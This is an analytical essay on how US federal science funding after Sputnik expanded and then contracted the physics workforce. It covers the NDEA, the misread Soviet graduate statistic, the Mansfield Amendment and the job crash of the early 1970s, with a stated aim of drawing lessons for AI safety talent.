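# State Technology-Race Funding After Sputnik: Its Effects on Research and What They Suggest for AI Safety Talent

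## What did the United States change after Sputnik?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year the United States had founded two research agencies, given its president a science adviser and passed a large education law, all in the name of national security. Federal spending on research and development (R&D) rose until the mid-1960s and then fell, and from about 1970 jobs collapsed in some of the fields that had grown fastest. Historians return to the episode because it followed from race framing, which presents a technology as a contest that must be won against a rival state. Many people now talk about artificial intelligence (AI) and China in those terms, so the earlier race offers evidence, of uneven quality, on how such a contest might affect the researchers who try to make AI safe.

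### American science before the satellite

Before the Second World War, the federal government funded little university science. Stephan (2015), in *The Endless Frontier*, gives an estimate of $31 million for all research at American universities and medical schools in 1940, nearly all of it from endowments, foundations and donors. Radar and the atomic bomb changed the government's view of what physicists could do for it. By the late 1940s, according to Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, the government was spending about a billion dollars a year on R&D, mainly through the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons complex. The Korean War then raised that spending permanently.

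Physics was the extreme case. Paul Forman's *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) found that defence-related agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Kaiser (2020) points out that their share rose even though in 1950 the government had set up the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency for basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a product. Total funding for basic physics also grew about 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the war.

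Forman's percentages count the Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency, which is reasonable, though it was officially civilian. They also measure who provided the money, not what physicists did with it. In an April 1953 address to the American Physical Society, printed in Physics Today (1953), the Commission's research director said that his division's programme was independent of all development and production work. Physics Today's *Cold war science* notes that, in the same decade, half of the Office of Naval Research's R&D money went to non-military research, mostly at universities. Still, physicists recognised their field's ties to defence. Ten months before Sputnik, Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that a great part of American physical research had borne on national security for fifteen years.

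American scientists depended on military funding before Sputnik, but by 1957 the military was losing interest in basic research. Early that year the secretary of defence, Charles Wilson, cut support for basic research by 10%, and the Air Force and Navy were preparing to cancel 600 research projects (Rigden, 2007, *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*).

### From alarm to legislation

The public reaction was close to panic. The labour leader Walter Reuther called Sputnik "a bloodless Pearl Harbor", and the physicist Edward Teller said on television that the country had lost a battle greater than Pearl Harbor. President Eisenhower was calmer, partly because he knew, but could not say, that the United States could have launched a satellite first if it had merged its open satellite programme with its secret missile programme, and that the intelligence behind the supposed "missile gap" was poor.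 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that his country had lagged well behind in both missiles and warheads. But a rocket that could lift 84 kilograms into orbit could also carry a weapon a long way, and the pressure on Eisenhower to act kept building.

On 15 October, Eisenhower met his science advisory committee. Its chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, told him that American science was still ahead in some respects but could lose its lead quickly, and asked him to appoint a presidential science adviser. James Killian, the president of MIT, added that science needed leadership more than money, although a lot of money followed. Rigden bases this account of the meeting on its minutes. Killian became the adviser on 7 November, and by December he had the support of a new President's Science Advisory Committee.

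The scientists also wanted the country to train more scientists. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, describes Rabi urging Eisenhower to use Sputnik as a pretext for doing so. The argument relied on a statistic that had circulated in Washington since before the launch, that Soviet universities were producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as American ones. The figure came from careful reports by Nicholas DeWitt, a Soviet émigré at Harvard, but people misread it. The ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, without science and mathematics. When science and mathematics were included and agriculture and health excluded, the Soviet lead shrank tenfold. In physics alone, the United States produced twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union. The reports were public, so anyone could have checked this.

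The first change was the creation of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in early 1958. Eisenhower put it inside the Pentagon but outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, which were fighting one another over missiles and space, and gave it the job of coordinating advanced, high-risk military research. Russell (2001), in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, argues that Sputnik triggered the agency's creation but that its design was older. He cites a history the agency commissioned in 1975, which describes a group of scientists who had worried since the early 1950s that government misused science. They already had "a rather complete agenda" when Sputnik caused alarm.

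That summer, the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) as a civilian agency and left weapons and military operations in space to the Pentagon. ARPA and NASA are both mission agencies, which fund research to serve a specific task. The NSF has no such task, but its budget also grew, from $3.5 million in 1952 to $158.6 million in 1960, according to Stephan. It is hard to say how much of that growth was due to Sputnik, because the NSF was already expanding quickly from almost nothing before 1957. Congress was willing to pay for science generally, including research unrelated to competition with the Soviet Union. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds research on disease, doubled between 1956 and 1958 and doubled again by 1960, to around $400 million.

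### The National Defense Education Act

The law that most clearly shows Sputnik's influence is the *National Defense Education Act* (NDEA) of 2 September 1958. In its opening section, Congress tied national security to how well the country trained its young people, especially in technical skills, and referred to a "present emergency". Kaiser calls the act the first significant federal aid to education since 1862. Schooling had been left to the states, and invoking national security was a way around that objection. The sums below are the limits Congress authorised for fiscal years 1959 to 1962, not actual spending.

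| Title | Purpose | Authorised over four years |
|---|---|---|
| II | Low-interest loans to college students | $295 million, plus up to $25 million in loans to colleges |
| III | School equipment and supervision in science, mathematics and modern languages | $300 million |
| IV | Graduate fellowships | 5,500 awards, no fixed sum |
| V | Testing and guidance in secondary schools | $88 million |
| VI | Language and area centres, institutes for language teachers | up to $61 million |
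| VII | Research on film, radio and television in teaching | $18 million |
| VIII | Vocational training for technicians | $60 million |

The fixed sums come to about $847 million. Adding the fellowships brings the total roughly in line with the $1 billion that historians usually quote. Very little of the money paid for research. The two biggest items were student loans and school equipment. Students could borrow up to $1,000 a year at 3% interest, and those who taught in a public school could have up to half the debt forgiven.

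The act also covered more fields than its reputation suggests. Under the text of the law, undergraduates received loans. Colleges had to give "special consideration" to students strong in science, mathematics, engineering or languages, and equally to good students who wanted to become schoolteachers, but needy students in other fields, such as history, could borrow too. The Title IV fellowships had no field restriction, so a fellow could study English literature. The university had to be starting or enlarging a graduate programme, the programme had to help spread graduate training across the country, and applicants who meant to teach in colleges had to be given preference. These terms differ from Kaiser's account, which says that Congress restricted the money to "defense" fields such as science, engineering and area studies, and that it paid for half a million undergraduate fellowships.

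### How large was the increase, and when did it come?

The best long series is the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D...*, which starts in 1953. The constant-dollar column is the federal share multiplied by real gross domestic product (GDP) from the same series, so it is approximate.

| Year | Federally funded R&D, % of GDP | Same, billions of 2017 dollars | R&D done in higher education (all funders), % of GDP |
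|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.71 | 21 | 0.07 |
| 1957 | 1.31 | 42 | 0.09 |
| 1964 | 1.86 | 78 | 0.20 |
| 1966 | 1.74 | 83 | 0.22 |
| 1970 | 1.40 | 74 | 0.23 |
| 1975 | 1.10 | 67 | 0.21 |

Federal R&D doubled in real terms in the four years before Sputnik had any chance to affect it, and then took about nine years to double again. On the total, then, the common story of a boom that began in October 1957 is wrong. The last column is a different matter. The growth of 1953 to 1957 took place overwhelmingly in companies, and universities barely shared in it. Between 1957 and 1964 the share of GDP going to research on campus more than doubled. For an academic scientist the years after Sputnik really were the boom, even though the country's R&D effort had been climbing for some time. (It also makes sense of the complaints of early 1957: total spending was soaring while the Pentagon trimmed basic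 research.)

The size of the decline also depends on the measure. As a share of GDP, federal R&D peaked in 1964, when it made up 67% of all American R&D, according to the same centre's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D...* (2025). By 1975 that share of GDP had dropped by about 40%. In constant dollars, federal R&D fell by closer to 20% from its 1966 peak. The GDP share fell further because the economy kept growing. University research funding from all sources mostly stopped growing. These figures combine all fields, so they can hide severe cuts in individual departments.

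A second official series, the U.S. government's *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, divides the spending by purpose. It shows defence R&D more than doubling between fiscal years 1958 and 1959. A change in what officials counted is a more likely explanation than a reaction to Sputnik, because the statistics centre's series has no such jump. The figures from 1960 on are more useful. Between 1960 and 1966, defence R&D rose only from $28 billion to $31 billion in constant (2000) dollars, while non-defence R&D rose from under $7 billion to $34 billion. Most of the growth in those years was therefore in civilian R&D, which included the work of NASA, the civilian agency racing the Soviets to the Moon.

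### How the money reaches a researcher

None of these totals settles how free a scientist was, because that depends on the form in which the money arrives.

Under a contract, an agency pays for work it wants done, so in principle the agency picks the topic. In practice, scientists could still have a good deal of room, as they did when the Navy's office put half its R&D money into non-military research.

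With a project grant, the researcher proposes the topic and other scientists judge it. Stephan writes that both the NSF and the NIH worked this way in the 1950s and saw themselves as assisting research rather than buying it. This leaves the choice to the profession, which has its own biases. The NSF filled its panels through what she calls the "old boys network", and it approved more than 80% of renewals, well above its rate for proposals in general. At the NIH, where renewals were also more likely to succeed, investigators became reluctant to change their line of research.

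A fellowship funds the student directly, so the student can work on any problem that a willing supervisor will oversee, though an NDEA fellow had to stay in the field of the award and in a programme the government had approved. The NIH at first chose its own fellows, then moved towards training grants, under which universities chose the trainees. A graduate student paid from a supervisor's contract or grant has much less choice of topic, because the funding is tied to the supervisor's project. Vannevar Bush, the wartime science chief whose 1945 report shaped the post-war system, had wanted to fund research and training separately. But Kaiser finds that the Pentagon's spending on basic research funded the education of nearly all physics graduate students after the war.

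An institutional grant goes to a university, for example to fund a building or a new doctoral programme, and the university's administrators make most of the choices. The NDEA included a small institutional grant, which paid the university up to $2,500 a year for each fellow towards the cost of the enlarged programme. Institutional grants encourage commitments, such as tenured posts and laboratories, that tend to outlast the money.

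### More research, a different mix, different rules

People who argue about Sputnik's effect on science often conflate three changes that can happen separately. The country may do more research in total. Some fields or questions may get a larger share of that research. The rules of work may also change, including who can be hired, what scientists may publish, and what employees have to sign.

The NDEA fellowships added graduate students in any subject but required every recipient to swear a loyalty affidavit. By contrast, the school-equipment money in Title III favoured science, mathematics and languages, while section 102 of the act forbade federal officials to control curriculum or staff. Wilson's 10% cut in early 1957 shifted the mix away from basic research in a year when total federal R&D was rising fast. These policies affected the total amount of research or teaching, its mix, and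 the rules attached to it in different ways, and evidence that would settle one of these effects is usually useless for the others. Spending series measure the total and, if detailed enough, the mix, but not secrecy or dismissals. Forman's 98% is compatible with the military steering physics closely or mostly leaving it alone.

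## How did the money enlarge the scientific workforce?

Training a physicist took several years, so the scientific workforce could not grow as quickly as research budgets, which Congress could double within a year. Still, between 1950 and 1963 the number of American scientists and engineers with doctorates rose by 136%, from 45,000 to 106,000, while the labour force as a whole grew by just under 17%. Kaiser, who quotes these figures in his study of booms and busts in university enrolment, finds that physics grew faster than any other science. Most of what follows concerns physics, which has the best data but was also the extreme case.

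### From grant to doctorate

From 1890 to 1941, the number of physics PhDs that American universities awarded each year doubled every thirteen years on average, more slowly than in chemistry, mathematics, history or English. At the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken eighteen years. From 1945 to 1951, the number doubled every 1.7 years. Some of this growth was recovery, since the war had emptied the graduate schools and the GI Bill then paid for veterans to study. But those conditions applied to every field, and physics still grew nearly twice as fast as chemistry. The number of physics PhDs levelled off in the 1950s, rose rapidly again soon after Sputnik, and peaked in 1971.

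Physics grew fastest before Sputnik, as did federal R&D as a whole. Population growth explains neither rise. The baby boomers did not begin to reach college until 1964, and Kaiser (2020) points out that people aged 25 to 29, the usual age for earning a doctorate, were a shrinking share of the population while the number of physics PhDs rose rapidly, and a growing share while it fell sharply.

Research funding grew first. In fiscal year 1959, the first that Congress budgeted after Sputnik, the National Science Foundation (NSF) raised its support for basic research programmes from about $25 million to almost $65 million. Professors with new grants could take on more graduate students, and fellowships supported others. According to Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, the NSF awarded 500 to 600 graduate fellowships a year in the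 1950s and around 1,000 a year in the 1960s. The National Defense Education Act (NDEA) funded additional fellowships from 1959.

Universities then opened new doctoral programmes. The number of American institutions awarding physics PhDs rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. The NDEA encouraged this by reserving its fellowships for new or growing programmes. New departments also needed professors with doctorates, so the expansion created some of the demand for its own graduates.

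The new doctorates came last. A student who took up one of the first NDEA fellowships in 1959 could hardly have finished before 1962 or 1963, so the people who received PhDs in the first years after Sputnik had started earlier, with older funding. NSF fellowships and constant-dollar federal R&D spending both peaked in 1966, but the number of physics PhDs kept rising for another five years. Many of the students attracted by the boom therefore graduated just as the jobs disappeared.

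Much of the older money came from the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted trained physicists as well as research. In 1950 Henry Smyth, a physicist and member of the Commission, described trained scientists as a "war commodity" that the country should stockpile and ration. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) quotes a Commission memo of July 1951 that proposed building one particle accelerator for every five physicists eager to use one. In 1953, three-quarters of those who finished a physics PhD with the Commission's support went to work for it.

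### How much did the education act contribute?

Kaiser credits the NDEA with a large part of the second rise. By his count, it funded 7,000 new graduate fellowships in four years, or 1,750 a year. American universities were then awarding about 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. He concludes that the act immediately raised the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by 70%.

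That figure is too high. The 1,750 includes fellows in every subject, while the 2,500 counts only scientific ones. If half the fellows had studied the humanities or social sciences, 70% would become 35%. The calculation also sets students who were starting a doctorate against students who were finishing one, and since many never finish, the number starting must have been well above 2,500. (The total of 7,000 is itself odd, because the 1958 act authorised only 5,500 fellowships for those years.)

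Two evaluations examined the act more directly. In 2005 the White House science office asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit centre that advises the government, how the act had affected American science and technology, especially the supply of teachers. In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) used existing data and historical texts to study four of the act's ten titles, which covered student loans, school equipment, graduate fellowships, and testing and guidance. They concluded that these titles "contributed to general upward trends" while in force, and enabled students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college.

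The conclusion about incomes is plausible, given how much of the money went into loans for needy students. The conclusion about trends is weak because the scientific workforce was already growing quickly before 1958, and the act could have added a lot or very little to that growth. Estimating its contribution requires knowing what would have happened without it, which is hard to work out for a programme that reached the whole country at once.

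The earlier evaluation, the National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977), followed the graduate fellows themselves. The Council drew up criteria of career achievement and treated the fellows' plans on receiving the PhD as an early indicator of their later careers. This is a sensible way to check whether the money went to people who did well, but a poor measure of how many scientists the act added, because some of the fellows would have earned doctorates anyway. Freeman and colleagues report, for example, that about 70% of NSF fellows had completed a PhD eleven years after starting, a higher rate than for graduate students in general, but the NSF had picked them for their promise. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed an award.

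*Investing in the Best and Brightest* (Freeman 2006) states flatly that NSF and NDEA fellowships drew a large number of young Americans into science and engineering. That may well be true, but neither evaluation of the NDEA establishes it.

### The comparison with Britain

Comparisons with other countries provide better evidence that American policy as a whole mattered. Kaiser compared the United States with Britain, which awarded similar degrees and had been its partner in building the atomic bomb. British physics also outgrew most other fields just after the war. But in the decade after Sputnik, the annual number of British physics PhDs doubled at exactly the same rate as PhDs in all fields. In Canada, physics grew more slowly than other fields over the same decade. In Australia, advanced training in physics grew roughly in line with the population, even after the country started a nuclear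 power programme in the mid-1950s.

These cases are evidence against the idea that Sputnik itself, or the general excitement about rockets and atoms, drew students into physics, because British students read the same news. The obvious difference is that the American government responded with far more money than the British government did.

The comparison does not show which American policy caused the difference, because research grants, fellowships, space contracts and draft deferments for science students all operated at once. I think it also gives the NDEA less support as a cause than one might expect. Kaiser tests whether physics outgrew other fields, but the act's graduate fellowships were open to every field, so they should have tended to increase growth in all of them. Research money from defence agencies, on which academic physics depended almost entirely, is a more likely cause of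 the gap. British physics also grew, keeping pace with an expanding university system.

The Soviet Union most resembled the United States. New physicists entered the Soviet workforce at an average annual growth rate of 10.7% between 1951 and 1974, more than one and a half times the rate for all scientists. This fits the view that rivalry between the superpowers drove the training of physicists in both countries. But because the average starts in 1951, before Sputnik, it cannot be used to separate the effect of Sputnik from that of the Cold War.

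### How the Soviet statistic was made

American officials based their view of Soviet progress on the "two to three times" ratio, a misreading of DeWitt's work. DeWitt published long reports in 1955 and 1961, and Alexander Korol, another émigré, published one at MIT in 1957. The CIA secretly funded the research centres where both men worked.

Neither Korol nor DeWitt trusted a simple comparison of Soviet and American student numbers. The two countries' degrees were not equivalent. Soviet students specialised so narrowly that one could train in refining precious metals as a branch of nonferrous metallurgy, and institutions relaxed their standards to meet the quotas of the five-year plans. The most serious problem was that extension and correspondence students made up a third of the Soviet totals in 1955 and more than half by 1960. Correspondence students posted their homework to overworked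 instructors and did no laboratory work. Korol refused to print the two countries' enrolments side by side. DeWitt printed such tables only after long warnings, and he attached an appendix on the "perplexities and pitfalls" of Soviet education statistics.

A rough calculation shows that part-time students plainly account for much of the Soviet lead in technical degrees. In Kaiser's summary of DeWitt's numbers, the United States awarded three degrees for every Soviet one counting only full-time students, and four for every three counting extension and correspondence students too. About 25% of the American degrees and 75% of the Soviet ones were in science and technology. With all students included, that gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 American technical degree for every 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 Soviet ones, which is the famous ratio. With only full-time students, it gives 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 American degrees for every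 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 Soviet ones, and the Soviet lead vanishes. The exact tie means little, because the split between subjects may have differed among full-time students.

Newspapers and officials left out the warnings. In November 1954 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Russia was overtaking the United States in training technicians. The story relied on a preview that DeWitt had published in *Science*. A year later the *Washington Post* reported that the Soviets had twice as many technical graduates. Spokesmen for the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission then repeated the "two to three times" figure in speeches and congressional testimony before Sputnik's launch.

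Physicists then took up the ratio themselves. Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, told colleagues that they had an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence public opinion. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, quoted the ratio to journalists and on the radio. His handwritten notes indicate that he did not know where it came from or how it had been calculated.

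### Was it a bubble?

Kaiser calls the result a speculative bubble. He takes the term from the economist Robert Shiller, who defines a bubble as a situation in which investors' enthusiasm, rather than a consistent estimate of real value, keeps prices temporarily high. In Kaiser's account, the press supplied the hype, Sputnik and the physicists amplified it, and the NDEA responded to the alarm by funding the training of still more students. None of this required anyone to lie, and Kaiser thinks the physicists behaved quite properly, since lobbying for the profession was their job.

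The rival to Kaiser's bubble explanation is the "cobweb" model that labour economists use. In this model, a rise in demand raises pay, and higher pay attracts students. Training takes years, so they arrive in large numbers after demand has been met. Pay then falls, fewer students enter, and the cycle starts again. The students are responding to real pay, with a delay, so the model doesn't need a false belief about the Soviet Union to explain the cycle. Kaiser objects that such models have never accurately predicted the supply of American scientists, as an expert panel of the National Research Council has admitted. The objection is fair, but it doesn't favour the bubble explanation, which has no record of successful forecasts either.

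I think the bubble account is about half right. It cannot explain the steepest growth, which ended in 1951, three years before DeWitt's figures appeared. It also fits poorly with the job market. Employers outnumbered applicants throughout the 1950s, and the country was still not training more physicists than it wanted to hire in 1963, when 449 students registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service and employers offered 514 jobs. The demand that later collapsed came largely from the government, and a misread statistic had helped persuade Congress to pay for it. That part of Kaiser's argument is convincing. But showing that the country valued physicists above their real worth would require a measure of that worth, which enrolment curves cannot provide.

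### More research, or better-paid researchers?

Even when demand is real, an increase in funding may not produce a proportional increase in research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from the fact that most R&D spending goes to salaries. If the number of scientists cannot rise quickly, employers with new government money compete for the same people and bid up their pay. Economists call this kind of supply inelastic. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of workers grows when pay rises by 1%.

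Suppose that 1,000 physicists earn $10,000 each, and the government raises the total payroll by 20%, from $10 million to $12 million. The elasticity of labor supply determines how much of the extra money hires more physicists and how much raises salaries.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in number of physicists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none |
| 0.25 | 15.7% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
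| 3 | 4.7% | 14.7% |

At an elasticity of 0.25, spending on physicists is up by a fifth and there are 37 more of them.

Goolsbee used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, and found that federal R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of the effects of R&D policy may be 30 to 50% too high, which would make the true effect between two-thirds and about three-quarters of the estimate. Companies with no government contracts also have to pay the higher salaries, so in his view public spending displaces some private research too.

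The pattern across fields makes a causal reading more believable. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on Goolsbee's results, pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such increase. A general boom in engineering would have raised pay for both groups. It is less clear how well the estimate fits the years just after Sputnik. Freeman and colleagues, who used the same survey, could take graduates' earnings from it only from 1968, so Goolsbee's result probably reflects later swings in spending.

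The main reply to Goolsbee is that the supply of researchers is inelastic only for a while. In *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, Van Reenen (2022) accepts that a country will find it hard to add researchers in the short run, but thinks their number is unlikely to be completely fixed, particularly when immigrants can fill posts. The number of doctoral scientists and engineers grew from 45,000 to 106,000 between 1950 and 1963, or almost 7% a year. Universities could sustain that pace for over a decade, although they could not have matched a sudden jump in funding.

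Freeman and colleagues provide the closest look at how students respond to money, using applications for the NSF's graduate fellowship in nine fields from 1969 to 2004. The NSF changed the fellowship's value abruptly and at irregular intervals. It raised the annual stipend from $3,900 in 1979 to $14,000 in 1991, let it fall behind graduate salaries, then roughly doubled it between 1999 and 2004. A 10% rise in the stipend, relative to what graduates aged 21 to 25 earned elsewhere, brought 8 to 10% more applications the following year, after adjusting for the number of new graduates in each field and each field's own trend.

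The same 10% rise increased the number of applicants with very high quantitative scores on the graduate entrance exam by about 12%. When the NSF gave 10% more awards, the winners' average quantitative score fell by only about one point on a scale from 200 to 800. So there seem to have been plenty of able students at the margin.

Still, the study begins after the boom and measures applications, and people who apply for a prestigious fellowship may be going to graduate school anyway. Van Reenen describes a Finnish study that comes closer to measuring the scientists themselves. Finland rapidly expanded its technical universities in the 1960s and 1970s, and Toivanen and Väänänen (2016) found that people who grew up near one were more likely to become engineers. Three new technical universities led to about 20% more US patents by Finnish inventors. This suggests that the spread of doctoral programmes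 across the United States may have mattered as much as the stipends.

Some evidence also counts against Goolsbee's claim about private research. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* cites economists who used changes in defence R&D to isolate the effect of public money in OECD countries and French firms. They found that when government-funded R&D rose by 10%, privately funded R&D rose by 4.3%, and that the increase reflected more research jobs as well as higher labour costs.

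These results are compatible because Goolsbee describes what happens while the number of trained people is more or less fixed. Higher pay is then partly a windfall for existing scientists, but it also attracts students, who increase the supply several years later. A government that pays for fellowships and new departments before it expands research contracts will therefore get more research for its money than one that does everything at once.

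### Who filled the new places

American officials who complained of a shortage of scientists were drawing on only part of the population. According to Kaiser, women earned about 16% of bachelor's degrees in physics and 4% of PhDs in the 1930s, but only 4% and 2% in the 1950s. The number of women did not necessarily fall, because the total number of degrees had grown so much, but nearly all the new places went to men.

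The GI Bill presumably explains some of the fall, since most veterans were men. The profession also put women at a disadvantage. Harvard's physics department had between three and seven women among about a hundred doctoral students in the 1950s. It registered the women through Radcliffe, the women's college, and kept their files separate, so they sometimes missed notices of the time and place of their exams. In 1962 women working in physics earned on average 30% less than men with the same level of education.

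Fellowships also went mostly to men. Freeman and colleagues found that women received about 5% of NSF graduate fellowships in the 1950s. In the programme's first decade, 12% of female applicants won an award, compared with 17% of all applicants. Those rates are not adjusted for grades or field, so they do not prove bias in the selection. The main reason women received so few fellowships was that few applied. By 2004 women received 55% of the awards, mainly because many more were taking science degrees.

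The evidence on race is thinner, because the NSF's fellowship records include ethnicity only from 1976. In 1953, during the boom, an advertisement for a physics post at the US Naval Academy invited applications only from those who were "white, male, and an American citizen". Two years later, the head of physics at Berkeley wrote that his department had never had a black graduate student. Berkeley then had the country's largest graduate programme in physics, and Kaiser notes that it had well over a hundred graduate students at a time.

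## What happened to researchers when the money was cut?

In 1967 employers in the USA wanted more physicists than American universities could train, and people from abroad and from other disciplines filled the remaining posts. By 1970 about 3,000 physicists with doctorates competed for 2,000 positions. These figures come from Lee Grodzins of MIT, who chaired the American Physical Society's committee on its members' economic troubles. Europhysics News' *More Physicists than Jobs in the USA* (1971) summarised his report as a warning to Europe.

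### How support fell

The decline began before Congress restricted military research. A January 1980 article in Physics Today dates the federal cutback from about 1967, and Grodzins found that government support for physics research first fell in real terms in 1968. Kaiser describes several pressures behind the decline. Pentagon auditors had begun to doubt that basic research on campuses was worth its cost. The Vietnam War turned many students against the Pentagon's presence on campus, and the need for troops led military planners to revoke the draft deferments that had kept science students in class for twenty years. In the early 1970s, détente with the Soviet Union and a stagnant, inflationary economy brought further cuts in federal spending on defence and education.

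The best-known restriction is the Mansfield Amendment, named after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Congress put it into *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorised military spending for fiscal year 1970. The amendment barred spending that money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Basic research was still allowed if it met this test, but researchers could seldom tie an open-ended physics study to a specific military function.

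The amendment applied only to funds authorised by the same act, and it became law on 19 November 1969, more than four months into the fiscal year. In October 1970 Congress adopted a looser rule in *Public Law 91-441* (1970). The secretary of defence now had to find only that a project had "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". But the new rule covered Defense Department money under any act. In the same law, Congress called for more government support for basic research, with a larger share of it to come through the NSF.

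The strict test therefore came too late to have started the decline, and it applied to only one year's funding. Its long-term influence is harder to measure. The 1970 rule kept the principle that every Pentagon research project needs a military rationale, which gave officials who already doubted the value of campus research a reason to refuse to fund it.

Military funding for university research fell much more sharply than the military research budget as a whole. Congress authorised about $7.2 billion for military research and development in 1970 and $7.05 billion in 1971, a drop of 2% before adjusting for inflation. But Pentagon funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered, according to *Retreating from Science* by Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026).

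### The physics job market

Historians most often quote figures from the physicists' placement service, which matched applicants with employers at the profession's meetings. Employers outnumbered job seekers into the mid-1960s. The 1971 figures below come from Kaiser, and the 1968 and 1970 figures come from Optica, the optics society.

| Year | Job seekers | Jobs | Seekers per job |
|---|---|---|---|
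| 1968 | nearly 1,000 | 253 | about 4 |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 20 |

These ratios exaggerate the problem. Gruner (1970), an NSF official, pointed out in *Why There Is a Job Shortage* that when the market tightens, universities hold back offers while candidates send out more applications. Delays also spread. If one university puts off hiring an assistant professor, the postdoctoral researcher who applied from a second university stays in their post, and a student at a third has to wait for that post to open.

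Koch (1971), the director of the American Institute of Physics, reported the results of an institute survey in *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970*. Of 1,545 people who had received physics doctorates in 1969–70, 1,106 replied. In September 1970, 43% of respondents had regular jobs lined up, 26% had temporary postdoctoral posts and 24% had no offer.

The institute then followed up, apparently with the graduates who had no offers or only temporary posts, and added people from its placement register. By February 1971, 35 of these 537 people were unemployed, 181 held temporary postdoctoral posts and 321 had regular jobs. A third of those in regular jobs used their physics training little, not at all or only as background.

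Unemployment among physicists was low even at the worst moment. Grodzins put it at 4% for new PhDs in January 1971, but still called that a disaster because graduates usually started looking for work six months before they finished. Allan Cartter, the chancellor of New York University, argued in December 1970 that people with doctorates rarely end up unemployed because they displace less qualified people. They instead lose the chance to do the work they trained for.

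Departures from the field are a better measure of the damage. Grodzins estimated that about 1,500 physicists with doctorates had left physics, out of a profession of just over 20,000 in 1967. Of the 1970 graduates, 14% left the country, and half of those who left were American citizens. Julia Menzel's *The last crisis of US physics* (Physics Today, 2026) describes a crash that lasted 15 years and was worse than the one physicists had endured in the Great Depression.

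Universities also trained fewer new researchers. Kaiser finds that the annual number of physics PhDs fell by 47% from the peak in the early 1970s to 1980, compared with 8% for all fields together. The number also fell by 42% in mathematics, 31% in chemistry and 30% in engineering.

### Why a small cut can strand thousands of graduates

Few physics jobs opened through retirement because the boom had made the workforce so young. The Physics Today editorial *How Long a Surplus?* (1970) estimated that replacing physicists who died or retired took as little as an eighth of each year's new doctorates. Growth in research and teaching absorbed the rest, in roughly equal numbers. Federal support for physics research had been growing by about 10% a year. When it levelled off, about half of the new doctorates became surplus.

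Because training takes years, the supply of physicists is slow to adjust to the job market. In Koch's survey, the typical new PhD had spent five years in graduate school, so those who graduated in 1970 had chosen physics in about 1965, when employers were still short of applicants.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a field has 10,000 posts, 100 people retire each year, and funding normally adds 200 posts a year. Each year, one student enters graduate school for every opening students see that year, and all of them finish five years later. In year 1 the government raises funding, and the field starts gaining 500 posts a year. In year 8 it cuts funding, and the field loses 50 posts a year for five years. Normal growth returns in year 13.

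| Year | Total posts at end | Openings each year | Entrants each year | Graduates each year | Balance each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 | even |
| 1–5 | 12,500 | 600 | 600 | 300 | 300 too few |
| 6–7 | 13,500 | 600 | 600 | 600 | even |
| 8–12 | 13,250 | 50 | 50 | 600 | 550 too many |
| 13 | 13,450 | 300 | 300 | 50 | 250 too few |

For the first five years, employers make up for the shortage of graduates by hiring people from elsewhere, as American physics did. Supply catches up with demand in year 6. Two years later funding is cut, and 12 graduates compete for every opening. The cut removes less than 2% of posts and leaves the field about a third larger than when the boom began, but 2,750 graduates cannot find jobs in it. New students sensibly avoid the field, which causes a shortage when growth returns.

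Real students respond less completely. Koch reported that the number of new graduate students in physics had fallen by about 20%. A partial drop like this would have made a later shortage milder but the surplus longer. Departments also spread the surplus over several years by keeping people on as students or postdoctoral researchers until they found work.

American physics later repeated the cycle. In Kaiser's account, military spending under President Reagan and fear of Japanese competition drew students back in the 1980s. From 1986, the NSF's director and colleagues warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010, based on a projection that left out demand. The job market collapsed again after the Cold War, and by 2002 the annual number of physics PhDs was 26% below its 1990s peak.

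### Separating the Pentagon's retreat from the wider slump

The fall in physics doctorates is not enough to show what effect the loss of defence money had, because history doctorates fell too, by 39% over the same years, and few historians had depended on the Pentagon. In the early 1970s, 2,481 young historians competed for 188 positions at the American Historical Association's meeting. Both fields depended on the growth of universities, which was slowing. Cartter had predicted in 1965 that colleges would soon have more than enough applicants for teaching posts.

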